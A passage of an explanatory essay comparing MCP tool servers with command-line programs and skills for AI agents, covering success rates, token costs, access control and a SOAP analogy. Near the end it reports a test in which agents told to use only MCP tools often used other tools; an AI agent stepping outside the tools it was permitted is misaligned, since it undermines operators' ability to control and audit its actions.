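| Generated command-line program | 83.3% | 82,942 |
| MCP tools | 91.7% | 28,838 |

Without documentation, success depended on how familiar the API was, with rates of 91.7% for GitHub, 41.7% for Singapore's bus service and 16.7% for Linear, a project tracker whose API uses GraphQL. A single general tool for Linear's GraphQL queries also did worse than specific tools, which seems to contradict Bechard and colleagues. This is probably because a general tool helps only if the model can guess what to send through it. Mao and Pradhan acknowledge that a carefully designed command-line program might close the gap with MCP. When they gave agents GitHub's full catalogue of 826 tools, MCP succeeded in every run and a command-line program with search succeeded in 87.5%. But every task needed a tool, so the tests don't show whether loading MCP tools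 hurts performance on tasks that don't need them.

Taken at face value, these numbers contradict the claim that a capable model does best with documentation alone. They do support the weaker claim that it can manage without MCP when it knows the service or when the API is good. GPT-5.4 and the models in Bechard's tests now have stronger successors, and Hou and colleagues' results suggest that the remaining difference in success is shrinking.

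### Why Willison came back

In August 2025, Simon Willison pointed out that the `gh` command gave an agent all the functions of GitHub's MCP server while using almost no tokens. By that November, he had stopped using MCP with coding agents. In July 2026, he wrote that skills had somewhat eclipsed MCP because an agent with a terminal could do most of the same work more flexibly.

By then he was returning to MCP, partly because the protocol was simpler and auditing and control were easier. He also thought that giving an agent a shell with internet access was "fraught with risk" and required a strong model, whereas models small enough to run on a laptop can use MCP tools reasonably well.

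With a common layer, an administrator at the stock-quote company can let an agent use `GetLastTradePrice` and withhold `BuyShares`, and the log shows each call by name. An agent with a shell and the company's key can send any request that the key allows. The administrator could issue a more limited key and block other addresses, but would have to do so separately for every service. Kenton Varda, whom Willison quotes, adds that an agent that writes its own login code from the documentation ends up holding the key, which the host should never reveal to it.

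This advantage shrinks as tools become more general. The single tool that closed Bechard's gap accepts any API request, so an administrator who allows that tool allows every request. Willison's Datasette server has a tool that accepts any SQL query, and he keeps it read-only for now. An operator has to choose how much an agent may do, and none of the comparisons of tokens and success measures the value of that choice.

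The evidence on small models is mixed. Haiku 4.5 was one of the two main models in Smithery's tests, where MCP did better. But in Hou and colleagues' tests, the command line helped the less capable models on data-heavy tasks, and the 27-billion-parameter model was cheapest to run in the two hosts without MCP. Small models seem to do better when each step is simple. Willison changed his SQL tool to label every value with its column name, because weaker models could lose track of which value belonged to which column.

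### The choice that SOAP faced

When Amazon offered its product data through both SOAP and plain HTTP, about four in five developers preferred plain HTTP. They already knew how to request a web page, much as a model can already use `gh`. SOAP's extra headers did little for them, just as central control of keys does little for a programmer who runs an agent alone on a laptop. SOAP's additions were useful to banks and insurers, as MCP's are to companies that run agents for their staff.

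SOAP and MCP burden different people, though. SOAP made extra work for programmers whenever two toolkits were incompatible. Much of MCP's overhead is in the host, and a host's makers can reduce it with tool search or code execution without asking server operators to change anything. A host without these features still has the full overhead.

Amazon's developers also chose for themselves, while agents' behaviour depends on the tools they are given. When Hou and colleagues gave models both MCP and commands, the models almost always used MCP, even where the commands would have worked better. *MCP vs CLI skills for agents*, by Arize, which sells software for monitoring agents, describes a test on GitHub in which agents told to use only MCP tools often used others, while agents with skills and a command line stayed within theirs more than 99% of the time. The models already knew GitHub's commands,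 but Hou and colleagues' commands were new to them. If familiarity explains the difference, agents will stop using MCP first for the services that programmers have written about most, and keep using it longest for a company's private systems.
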